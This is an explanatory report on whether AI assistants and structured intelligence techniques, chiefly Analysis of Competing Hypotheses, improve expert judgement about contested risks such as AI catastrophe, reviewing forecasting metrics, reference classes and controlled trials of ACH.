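# Can AI assistants improve expert judgement about contested risks?

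## What would count as better judgement about a contested risk?

A contested risk is a possible harm whose likelihood informed people dispute and past frequencies cannot settle. One example is catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Prominent individuals also disagree widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, for the view that such an outcome is much less likely than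 a nuclear holocaust. Estimates differ partly because "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation, or a loss of human control, to others.

Intelligence agencies have dealt with disputed, one-off questions for decades, and they train analysts to answer them using written, step-by-step procedures. Companies and research groups now build or propose AI assistants for much the same purpose. An AI assistant here is a language-model tool that a person consults while forming a judgement. Both the procedures and the assistants are meant to improve judgement, but "better judgement" can mean several things, and a method can improve one of them while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

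### Why past frequencies do not settle the matter

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. That group is called a reference class, and the estimate depends on which class the insurer picks. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives an example in which this choice might change the estimate by 20% or so. Analysts can sometimes get a usable number even for an event nobody has seen, such as an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency because the system is purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and how people govern it.

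The most direct attempt to find reference classes produced estimates that depend heavily on which class is chosen. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collected classes to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong. One is known threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovae and engineered pandemics, which give a weighted average extinction risk of about 0.005% over fifty years. Another is the arrival of a newly capable species, after which about 6.7% of other species died out on a weighted arithmetic mean, or 0.5% on a geometric one. Across all the ways of combining and interpreting the classes, the estimated probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

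Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise is worth doing, because some reference classes are more plausible than others and the list shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that animal extinctions and past inventions carry no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Even if Freitas-Groff is right, the top of the range is still more than a thousand times the bottom. That leaves expert judgement, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats as the standard recourse where no historical data exist. Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, gives a figure of 10% to 20%, but told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

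### Accuracy, calibration, coherence, reasoning quality and agreement

Accuracy is how close a judgement comes to the true outcome, or to the correct probability where somebody knows it. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

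A single score means little because a good forecast can score badly by chance, but this luck averages out over many questions. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

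The same formula barely penalises large relative errors about very unlikely events, which matters a good deal for catastrophes. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is wrong by a factor of ten thousand, but the expected penalty is only about 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated how long a track record would have to be to reveal this fault. They imagine two forecasters who give the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each forecaster would have to answer on the order of a trillion questions for the better one to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

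That number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different sets of questions, and chance differences between the sets outweigh a tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, the same calculation would give a number on the order of a hundred thousand, which is still too many for a human forecaster in practice. A person with an excellent record on elections and wars can also be wildly wrong about extinction without it showing in their record.

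Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a person is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the things they call 70% likely will happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that if one groups forecasts by their stated probability, the condition for calibration becomes equivalent to one frequentist definition of probability. Assessing calibration therefore involves the same difficulty with reference classes, because we have to decide which past forecasts are similar enough to tell us anything about this one.

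A person's probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. For example, extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert answers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who gives those answers and expects progress at one of those two speeds cannot coherently put the overall chance at 15%, because it must lie between 2% and 10%. Software can check this without waiting for the outcome, so coherence is probably the easiest of these things to improve. But coherence does little to ensure accuracy, since a 99% chance of disaster and a 1% chance of safety are as coherent as the reverse.

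Reasoning quality is how well argued human raters find a report, whether or not its conclusion is true. They may check whether the writer separates assumptions from judgements, considers alternatives and describes how reliable the sources are. These habits make a report more useful to readers, but they also make a wrong conclusion more persuasive.

Agreement can rise without any improvement in the other four criteria. Kauk put the researchers' survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers varied five times as much. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, so the result is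 not equivalent to 241 separate opinions. But agreement can also have a good cause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a study by Field, who found that experts disagree partly because some have encountered more of the main arguments about AI safety than others. If a tool brought everyone up to date on those arguments, and their opinions then moved closer together, the new agreement would deserve some weight.

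Trials of such tools compare groups of people, and researchers often report the result as an effect size, d. This is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individuals differ. Suppose people working alone average a Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better, people with a tool average 0.17, and the standard deviation is 0.10. Then d is 0.3 in favour of the tool. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tool user does better than about 62% of those working alone. With a d of 0.8, the figure would be 79%. Because d has no units, readers can compare a trial that scored forecasts with one in which raters graded essays. That comparison can mislead, because a large d for reasoning quality is not evidence about accuracy.

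### How intelligence agencies came to use structured techniques

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), used cognitive psychology to explain why analysts misread evidence. He recommended that analysts set out their reasoning in explicit steps. His best-known procedure is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

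This approach gained official backing because of two US intelligence failures. Agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq they wrongly judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 then required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies carried out "alternative analysis", which means testing a report's conclusions against other readings of the evidence.

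Procedures like Heuer's are called structured analytic techniques. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) describe three families of them. Diagnostic techniques, such as ACH or a check of key assumptions, lay out the logic of an argument. Contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view, for example by appointing a devil's advocate. Imaginative techniques generate scenarios and new ideas. By the time of the review, the Defense Intelligence Agency was training all its new analysts in four of these techniques, and the Marine Corps had a set of 28.

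The agencies adopted these techniques largely because they sounded right. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson said that a technique has "face validity" if it was designed to counter a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to do so. That is a reasonable ground for trying a technique but not for assuming that it works, and almost nobody checked. Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the charter or the resources to test the techniques systematically. When the RAND team interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014, it found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies graded samples of their reports for analytic quality but did not try to grade accuracy.

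The few older studies that Artner and colleagues found gave mixed results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson answered that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. Academic studies of the devil's advocate found that it does not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes leaves them more confident in their existing view. Many analysts also objected that the techniques take too long.

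RAND's own pilot study reviewed finished intelligence reports. Six of 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 explicitly used a structured technique, as did four of 14 National Intelligence Council papers (two of them only in a box or an appendix) and eight of 20 reports from 2013 by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The reports that used a technique generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications, while the others tended to assume that present trends would continue. The reviewers did not check whether either group turned out to be right, and the analysts who chose to use a technique may have differed from the rest in skill, time or subject. The pilot is therefore modest evidence about reasoning quality, and RAND offered it mainly as a model for a larger study.

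### The AI tools on offer

Two organisations have explained unusually clearly what AI might add. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a series of proposals in February 2026, with an overview in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*. Elicit makes software that helps people find and interpret scientific literature, and its chief executive described the company's wider ambition in an October 2025 talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*. Most of Forethought's proposals are product sketches. Elicit's software exists, but most of its users ask about medicine and pharmaceuticals, and the features closest to risk analysis were still unfinished at the time of the talk.

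Some of these tools structure a person's reasoning. In Elicit's demonstration, the user asks what would happen if California tried to secede from the United States, then chooses which kinds of source and which aspects of the outcome matter. The software returns a table of possible outcomes, each with a probability, political consequences and a timeline, and the user can click any entry to see the quotation behind it. The scenario planner in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) would run hundreds of simulations in ordinary language. Language models would play the main actors, another model would act as "game master" and decide what follows from each move, and the user would see the likelihood of key outcomes and the points at which small changes could tip the result. A companion tool would take a news event and list several explanations with the evidence for each, much as an analyst does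 by hand in ACH.

Other tools make forecasts. Forethought's version turns a loose question into several precise ones that events could settle, looks up reference classes and other relevant information for each, and produces probabilities with an explanation. It is meant to match the answers of a superforecaster, someone with one of the best records in scored forecasting tournaments, for the effort of a web search. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, described in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), already does some of this in public, with AI forecasters estimating the probabilities of AI disasters of various sizes.

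The last group of proposals concerns argument and mediation. Elicit's chief executive points to Decision Mate, a project in which an AI system talks to every member of a group at the same time, passes relevant information between them and helps them reach a decision they can all accept. Forethought proposes similar facilitation for large groups, along with automated negotiation and fast, cheap arbitration of disputes. An earlier Forethought essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggests experiments to find out which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions whose answers are hard to check.

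These groups of tools are meant to improve different things. A structured table mostly helps with reasoning quality, and perhaps coherence. A forecasting system is judged on accuracy and calibration. A mediator that brings a group to consensus has produced agreement, but showing that the consensus is closer to the truth would take separate evidence.

The designers expect large benefits, partly because scenario planning now takes workshops and a lot of expert time, while a machine can weigh the evidence on every factor in a long list, which people lack the patience to do. Forethought adds that if many people had access to similar analyses, it would be harder to manipulate them or to profit from knowing more than they do. Elicit's chief executive stresses speed, arguing that once AI does much of the research on AI, there may be only six to twelve months before superintelligence, so the ability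 to understand events has to grow faster than the ability to cause them.

The 2024 essay makes the boldest claim. Its author thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone in power wants a takeover but many of them underestimate the danger. If people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, the author's probability of a takeover "would more than halve". This is a personal estimate, and it assumes that better-calibrated people would be more worried. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the opposite, because they think selection and group pressure inflate the estimates of both AI researchers and forecasters. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether a tool that raised or lowered its users' estimates had improved their judgement.

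Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* treats ordinary forecasting as the favourable case for testing, because questions resolve and developers can score the answers and train on the scores. Testing is harder for conceptual questions, where users may reward whatever answers they find satisfying, and for very long-run forecasts, which resolve too late for the answers to be of use. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend on both. In its design sketches, Forethought acknowledges that a planner's scenarios about 2030 can't be shown to be informative before then. Developers can meanwhile test the planner on historical cases or compare it with expert opinion, but Forethought thinks neither check would fully distinguish an understanding of how events unfold from an ability to write coherent stories.

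## Does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses make analysts more accurate?

Both the US and British governments recommend Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in handbooks for analysts. The US handbook, from 2009, calls it "a highly effective technique" for dealing with large amounts of data. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the handbook cites no evidence for this. The controlled trials since then have found no gain in accuracy, though most were too small to rule out a modest one.

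### The eight steps

Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects revised versions of articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. In its chapter on ACH, he writes that analysts commonly pick the answer they suspect is right, look for information that supports it, and stop when they find enough. Most of that information usually fits other answers too.

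The analyst works through eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one. This includes the analyst's own assumptions, and things that ought to have happened if a hypothesis were true but did not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
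4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Draw a tentative conclusion by trying to disprove the hypotheses. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and what would follow if they were wrong or an adversary had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
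8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion needs another look.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important, because it forces analysts to ask how useful each piece of evidence is. A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer uses the example of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public promise of restraint by Saddam Hussein would be weak evidence, because he might make it whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be stronger evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

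Later versions of ACH assign numbers to the marks. A piece of evidence scores −1 if it is inconsistent with a hypothesis and −2 if it is highly inconsistent. Analysts may also record +1 or +2 for consistent evidence, but they leave these out of the total. Some versions then adjust the negative scores for the credibility and relevance of the source.

### Contrary evidence and Bayes' theorem

Leaving out the positive scores can change which hypothesis wins. Mandel and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence, in which the hypothesis with far more support loses. The table below uses their ratings for an imaginary factory fire and adds assumed probabilities of finding each clue if the fire was arson and if it was an accident.

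| Clue | Rating for arson | Rating for accident | Probability if arson | Probability if accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner was in debt | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The alarm was off | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The fire began outside working hours | +2 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Valuable stock had left the building that week | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The fire began in a locked room with no wiring | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
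| ACH total (negative ratings only) | −2 | −1 | | |
| Product of the probabilities | | | 0.066 | 0.026 |

An accident has the better ACH total, so an investigator who follows the rule concludes that the fire was probably an accident. Bayes' theorem gives the opposite answer. It is the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply their starting odds by the ratio of their P(E | H) values. We can ignore P(E) because it is the same for both.

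If arson and accident started out equally likely, the odds of arson are now 0.066 to 0.026, or about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. The locked room favours an accident by 3 to 1, but the other four clues together favour arson by 7.5 to 1. But if only one such fire in five is arson, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and the same evidence raises the probability of arson from 20% to 38%. Statisticians call this starting frequency a base rate, and ACH has no step for including it.

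Heuer justified the rule by arguing that evidence consistent with one hypothesis is often consistent with several, while a single contrary fact may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Both points are true and fit Bayes' theorem, by which a clue that is equally probable under every hypothesis leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and a clue that is impossible under one hypothesis eliminates it. But a single fact rarely eliminates a hypothesis in intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. That argument concerns universal claims, whereas analysts assess particular ones, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon.

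The scores also depend on how harshly an analyst marks. Suppose three analysts agree that five clues count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B, but differ on what deserves a −2. They all give each clue against A a −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst gives each clue against B a −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second gives two of them a −2 and the other a −1, so the hypotheses tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives each a −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

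Heuer called the count only "a rough ranking" and suggested analysts could write probabilities in the cells instead of pluses and minuses. Those would be the P(E | H) values that Bayes' theorem requires, but the usual form of ACH does not ask analysts to multiply them or combine them with a base rate.

### Fifty analysts and a captive

The most informative trial took place at a British intelligence organisation, with 50 analysts who were attending a training course. They were 28 years old on average, with 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a test problem. The other half tackled the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. Mandel and colleagues analysed the answers to a questionnaire. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*,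 analysed the same people's written working, so the two papers are based on one experiment.

In the problem, the analysts had to give the probability that a man captured in an invented region belonged to each of its four tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts learned twelve facts about the man, including that he was under 40, spoke Zimban and did not practise a religion. They also learned how common each characteristic was in each tribe. A truth serum guaranteed that the man's answers were honest.

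This problem has a correct answer, which the researchers calculated in the same way as in the fire example. They multiplied each tribe's share of the population by the probabilities of the twelve facts, treating the facts as independent within each tribe. The man has a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

The main measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones. It was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without (d = 0.43). Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have had an error of 0.33. If ACH made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in error with ACH runs from a decrease of 0.02 to an increase of 0.11. This is compatible with a small benefit or a substantial harm,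 but not with a large benefit, at least on this problem.

Because ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, Mandel and colleagues also compared each analyst's ranking of the four tribes with the correct ranking. The average correlation was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without, where 1 is a perfect match. That difference is also well within what chance could produce. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH named the right tribe as the most likely, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer.

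Base rates strongly affected the correct answer. If the four tribes were equally common, the twelve clues would make the man most likely to be an Acanda, at 36%. The Acanda come last in the correct answer only because they are so rare. Just three of the 25 analysts in the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. An analyst who ignored all twelve clues and gave the population shares as the answer would have had an error of about 0.10, less than half the average error in either group.

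The tribes differed in size, so the problem was a hard test for ACH, which has no step for base rates. Real questions also have more and less common answers, so this did not make the test unfair. But the result might have been more favourable to ACH if the tribes had been equal in size.

### Skipped steps and well-judged clues

The analysts' notes show where the two groups differed. Some totals in the table are below 25 because the researchers could not always tell from the notes what an analyst had done.

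| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified all twelve clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of which clues were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few clues | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Counted only contrary evidence | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Scored the clues consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

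ACH clearly changed how people worked, and some changes look like improvements. More analysts considered all the evidence and tested their conclusions. But only five of the 25 followed its central rule of counting only contrary evidence, although they had just learned it and had the instructions in front of them. Nineteen counted evidence on both sides. Ten skipped the check on critical clues, and seven did not name any future event to watch for. In nine cases the final conclusion did not follow from the matrix.

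The analysts departed from the instructions mainly by counting supporting evidence, which was probably sensible because such evidence is informative. This weakens the objection that the experiment reveals little about ACH because the analysts only partly followed it. Organisations also depart from the instructions. Dhami and colleagues note that the British handbook tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true and then add up the scores, which is a different method even though the handbook calls it ACH.

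An AI assistant could complete every step without getting tired or losing track of its scoring. But it could also apply the counting rule without exception, a mistake these analysts mostly avoided. Designers would therefore need to decide which parts of the technique are worth automating.

ACH had its clearest success in an intermediate task, judging how useful each clue was. The analysts rated the clues after giving their probabilities, and the researchers compared these ratings with a statistical measure of how much knowing a clue improves the chance of picking the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group. This difference is very large (d = 1.59) and almost certainly not due to chance.

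Better ratings did not lead to better conclusions. Among the ACH users, those who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate than the rest (rating quality had a correlation of −0.10 with error). In the other group, good raters made noticeably smaller errors (−0.42). Mandel and colleagues speculate that ACH users learn to compare what one clue implies for each hypothesis, across a row, but then have only a crude sum for combining the clues within a column. They did not predict this pattern and call for replication. With 25 people in each group, two correlations can easily differ this much by chance. Regardless of that difference, the ACH group's better ratings did not reduce its error, which is a reason to be careful with any tool whose makers measure only an intermediate skill.

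### Making probabilities add up

Much of the analysts' error came from giving probabilities that added up to too much. The four tribes were the only possibilities, so their probabilities should have summed to 100%, but on average they summed to 154% in the group without ACH and 177% in the ACH group. When the same people judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers summed to 98% and 95% respectively. People tend to give a possibility more total probability when they judge its parts separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Someone who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by listing many routes to it and adding up their probabilities could make the same mistake.

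Coherentisation repairs such answers after people have given them, by replacing a set of probabilities with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. In Mandel and colleagues' example, an analyst gives the four tribes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. The nearest set that sums to 1 is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. "Nearest" means the smallest straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here, four changes of 0.05 give a distance of 0.10. This distance also measures how incoherent the original answers were.

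When the researchers did this for all 50 analysts, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, so most of the apparent harm from ACH had come from totals that were too high. A simpler correction, dividing each probability by the total, did slightly better on this problem, with an error of 0.13. Averaging the coherentised answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original 0.23. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining the answers of two or three analysts.

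Mandel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the effect of averaging, because averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount. Random answers average about 25% for each tribe, and answering 25% for all four gives an error of only 0.13. So much of the improvement came from averaging out extreme answers, which requires no knowledge of the problem. The analysts' answers did reflect some knowledge, though, because the ranking of the tribes became more accurate as more analysts' answers were averaged, which did not happen with random answers.

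Software can easily apply these repairs without anyone learning a new technique. The repairs cannot supply information that nobody used, and they depend on the hypotheses being mutually exclusive and covering every possibility. Researchers have tested averaging more thoroughly in forecasting tournaments, where the questions are real and the forecasters have to find their own evidence.

### The other trials

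An early experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. They gave people evidence that first favoured one hypothesis and later supported another. ACH reduced the bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, who were less biased to begin with. It did not make either group more willing to switch hypotheses. The experiment had only 24 participants in four conditions, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

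Whitesmith (2019) used an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), people acting as analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities became less coherent, and they were not significantly more or less accurate than a control group. Their averaged judgements were more accurate before ACH than after, and this difference grew as the researchers averaged more people's judgements. ACH users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap obvious.

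One objection to all of these experiments is that real evidence is vaguer and less trustworthy. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to address this with a more realistic task. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check that rated one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with NATO-style reliability codes. Participants first said what probability each phrase or code meant to them, so that the researchers could work out what each person should conclude given those probabilities.

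For example, suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, expects a weak informant to be right 55% of the time and expects a strong one to be right 95% of the time. According to the background check, the suspect is likely to be a street artist, and the weak informant agrees. By Bayes' theorem, this agreement raises the probability that he is a street artist from 75% to 79%. The strong informant then says he is a gang member, which lowers the probability to 16%.

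Most people moved much less than this, with or without ACH. Their own assumptions implied probabilities that were on average 33 percentage points away from 50%, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away. In both groups, the probabilities of the two answers added up to more than 100%. ACH users were slightly less consistent when they saw the same case with the roles reversed (d = 0.20, just short of statistical significance). They also gave about a third as much weight to evidence they considered no better than a coin toss as they gave to fully reliable evidence. The suspects had no true identity, so the study tested coherence, not accuracy.

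The last trial tested ACH in law rather than intelligence. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) trained some of 191 law students in ACH, gave the others information about cognitive bias, and then asked them all to investigate a suspect. Both groups mostly asked questions that might clear the suspect, and their ratings of the likelihood of guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

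Together with the British trial, these make six experiments, reported in seven articles. ACH showed little or no overall benefit, and in some experiments it made judgements less coherent. The ratings of clues suggest that parts of it may still help. Mandel is an author of four of the seven articles, but Whitesmith's and Maegherman's teams also found no benefit.

Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) also tested one feature of ACH separately, its layout of hypotheses in columns, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. They gave 161 university students and staff evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. They designed the problem so that people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis and everyone else would choose the other. With hypotheses in columns, 62% of people chose the answer that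 suggests confirmation bias. When the same table had hypotheses in rows, 39% did, and when the evidence was in plain text, 67% did. The researchers think rows make it easier to follow one hypothesis at a time. If the result holds up, designers of software that compares hypotheses in a table could easily put each hypothesis in its own row.

In a second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. About two-thirds balanced the evidence on both sides. If confirmation bias of this kind is uncommon among analysts, a technique for reducing it can't help them much.

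### What the defenders say

Some reviewers have read the evidence more favourably. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on twelve structured techniques and found moderate to strong support for three, including ACH. In a 2017 article, Coulthart wrote that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the existing studies were small, often lacked a suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy. Coulthart was also writing before the larger trials.

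Coulthart's dissertation found that weighing the evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, which is the central rule of ACH. A small experiment with 21 graduate students also suggested this. The dissertation includes a survey of 80 analysts at a US agency, a third of whom said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who had training in the techniques or thought them valuable used them more. Time pressure had no detectable effect on use, despite the common complaint that the techniques take too long.

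The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes an older result in favour of ACH. In a paper from January 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage. The later trials did not reproduce this result.

Another defence of ACH is that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer wrote that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He thought the procedure had served its purpose if it led analysts to consider something they would otherwise have overlooked, and he valued the matrix as a record that others could check. By this standard the British trial was a partial success, since ACH users considered more of the evidence and questioned their conclusions more often. But a record is of limited use to a reviewer if the conclusion does not follow from it, as happened with nine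 of the 25 analysts. Heuer also introduced ACH as a way to overcome the mental limitations that make "prescient" analysis difficult, so people who adopt it for that reason can reasonably ask whether its users are right more often.

The strongest objection is that the task was artificial, because real analysts do not receive a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages for every clue. Mandel and colleagues accept this but see no reason why ACH should help with a messy problem when it does not help with a tidy one. That reply is persuasive about scoring evidence but weaker about the first step, in which a group tries to think of every explanation. Participants were given the captive's four possible tribes, so they could not gain by thinking of a fifth. In a real crisis, an analyst may go wrong because nobody thought of the true explanation, and the British trial could not show whether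 ACH helps with that.

### How large an effect the trials could detect

A small trial can miss a real benefit. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 25 people per group, as in the British trial, d has to be about 0.8. An effect that large would be obvious in practice, and few people would expect it from half a day's training. Detecting the difference of 0.43 that the trial observed against ACH would have required about 85 people per group, and detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would require about 390.

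A benefit of d = 0.2 could still be worth having if an agency trained thousands of analysts at little cost, but even the 227 people in Karvetski and Mandel's experiment were far too few to detect it reliably. All 50 British analysts worked on the same problem. A convincing trial would need more participants and many different problems, including some with equal base rates and some in which the correct hypothesis is not on the list.

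## Do reasoning platforms produce better-argued reports?

Software can do some of the work that a technique such as ACH requires, such as keeping the matrix in order, collecting comments from colleagues and multiplying probabilities correctly. US agencies have paid for several such systems since the early 2000s. Graders scored reports written with the later systems much higher than reports written without them, but it is less clear that those reports were right more often.

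### ACH on a screen

*Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Pirolli, Good and colleagues, 2004) tested a program called ACH0, which laid out Heuer's matrix as a table. Users could sort the evidence by date, by type of source or by how well it separated the hypotheses. Twelve students in an intelligence class at the Naval Postgraduate School used the program, and thirteen used ACH with paper and rulers. Everyone worked on the same two cases, with 45 minutes for the first and 75 for the second.

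The program made the work feel lighter but did not change the analysis much. On a seven-point scale, its users rated their workload at 3.9, while the paper group rated theirs at 5.1. The two groups listed similar numbers of hypotheses (3.4 with the program and 3.6 on paper in the first case, 4.3 and 3.8 in the second). They also entered similar amounts of evidence and marked similar shares of it as inconsistent. The groups were so small that the trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 1.1 or larger. The researchers did not report whether anyone's conclusions were correct.

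In a companion test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, six naval reservists solved one problem in their usual way, without ACH, and then another with the program. They considered more hypotheses with the program and expected it to improve their reports. But everyone used it second, so practice may explain some of the difference. Only one of the six sorted the evidence, one of the few things people can do with the program but not on paper.

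### The CREATE programme

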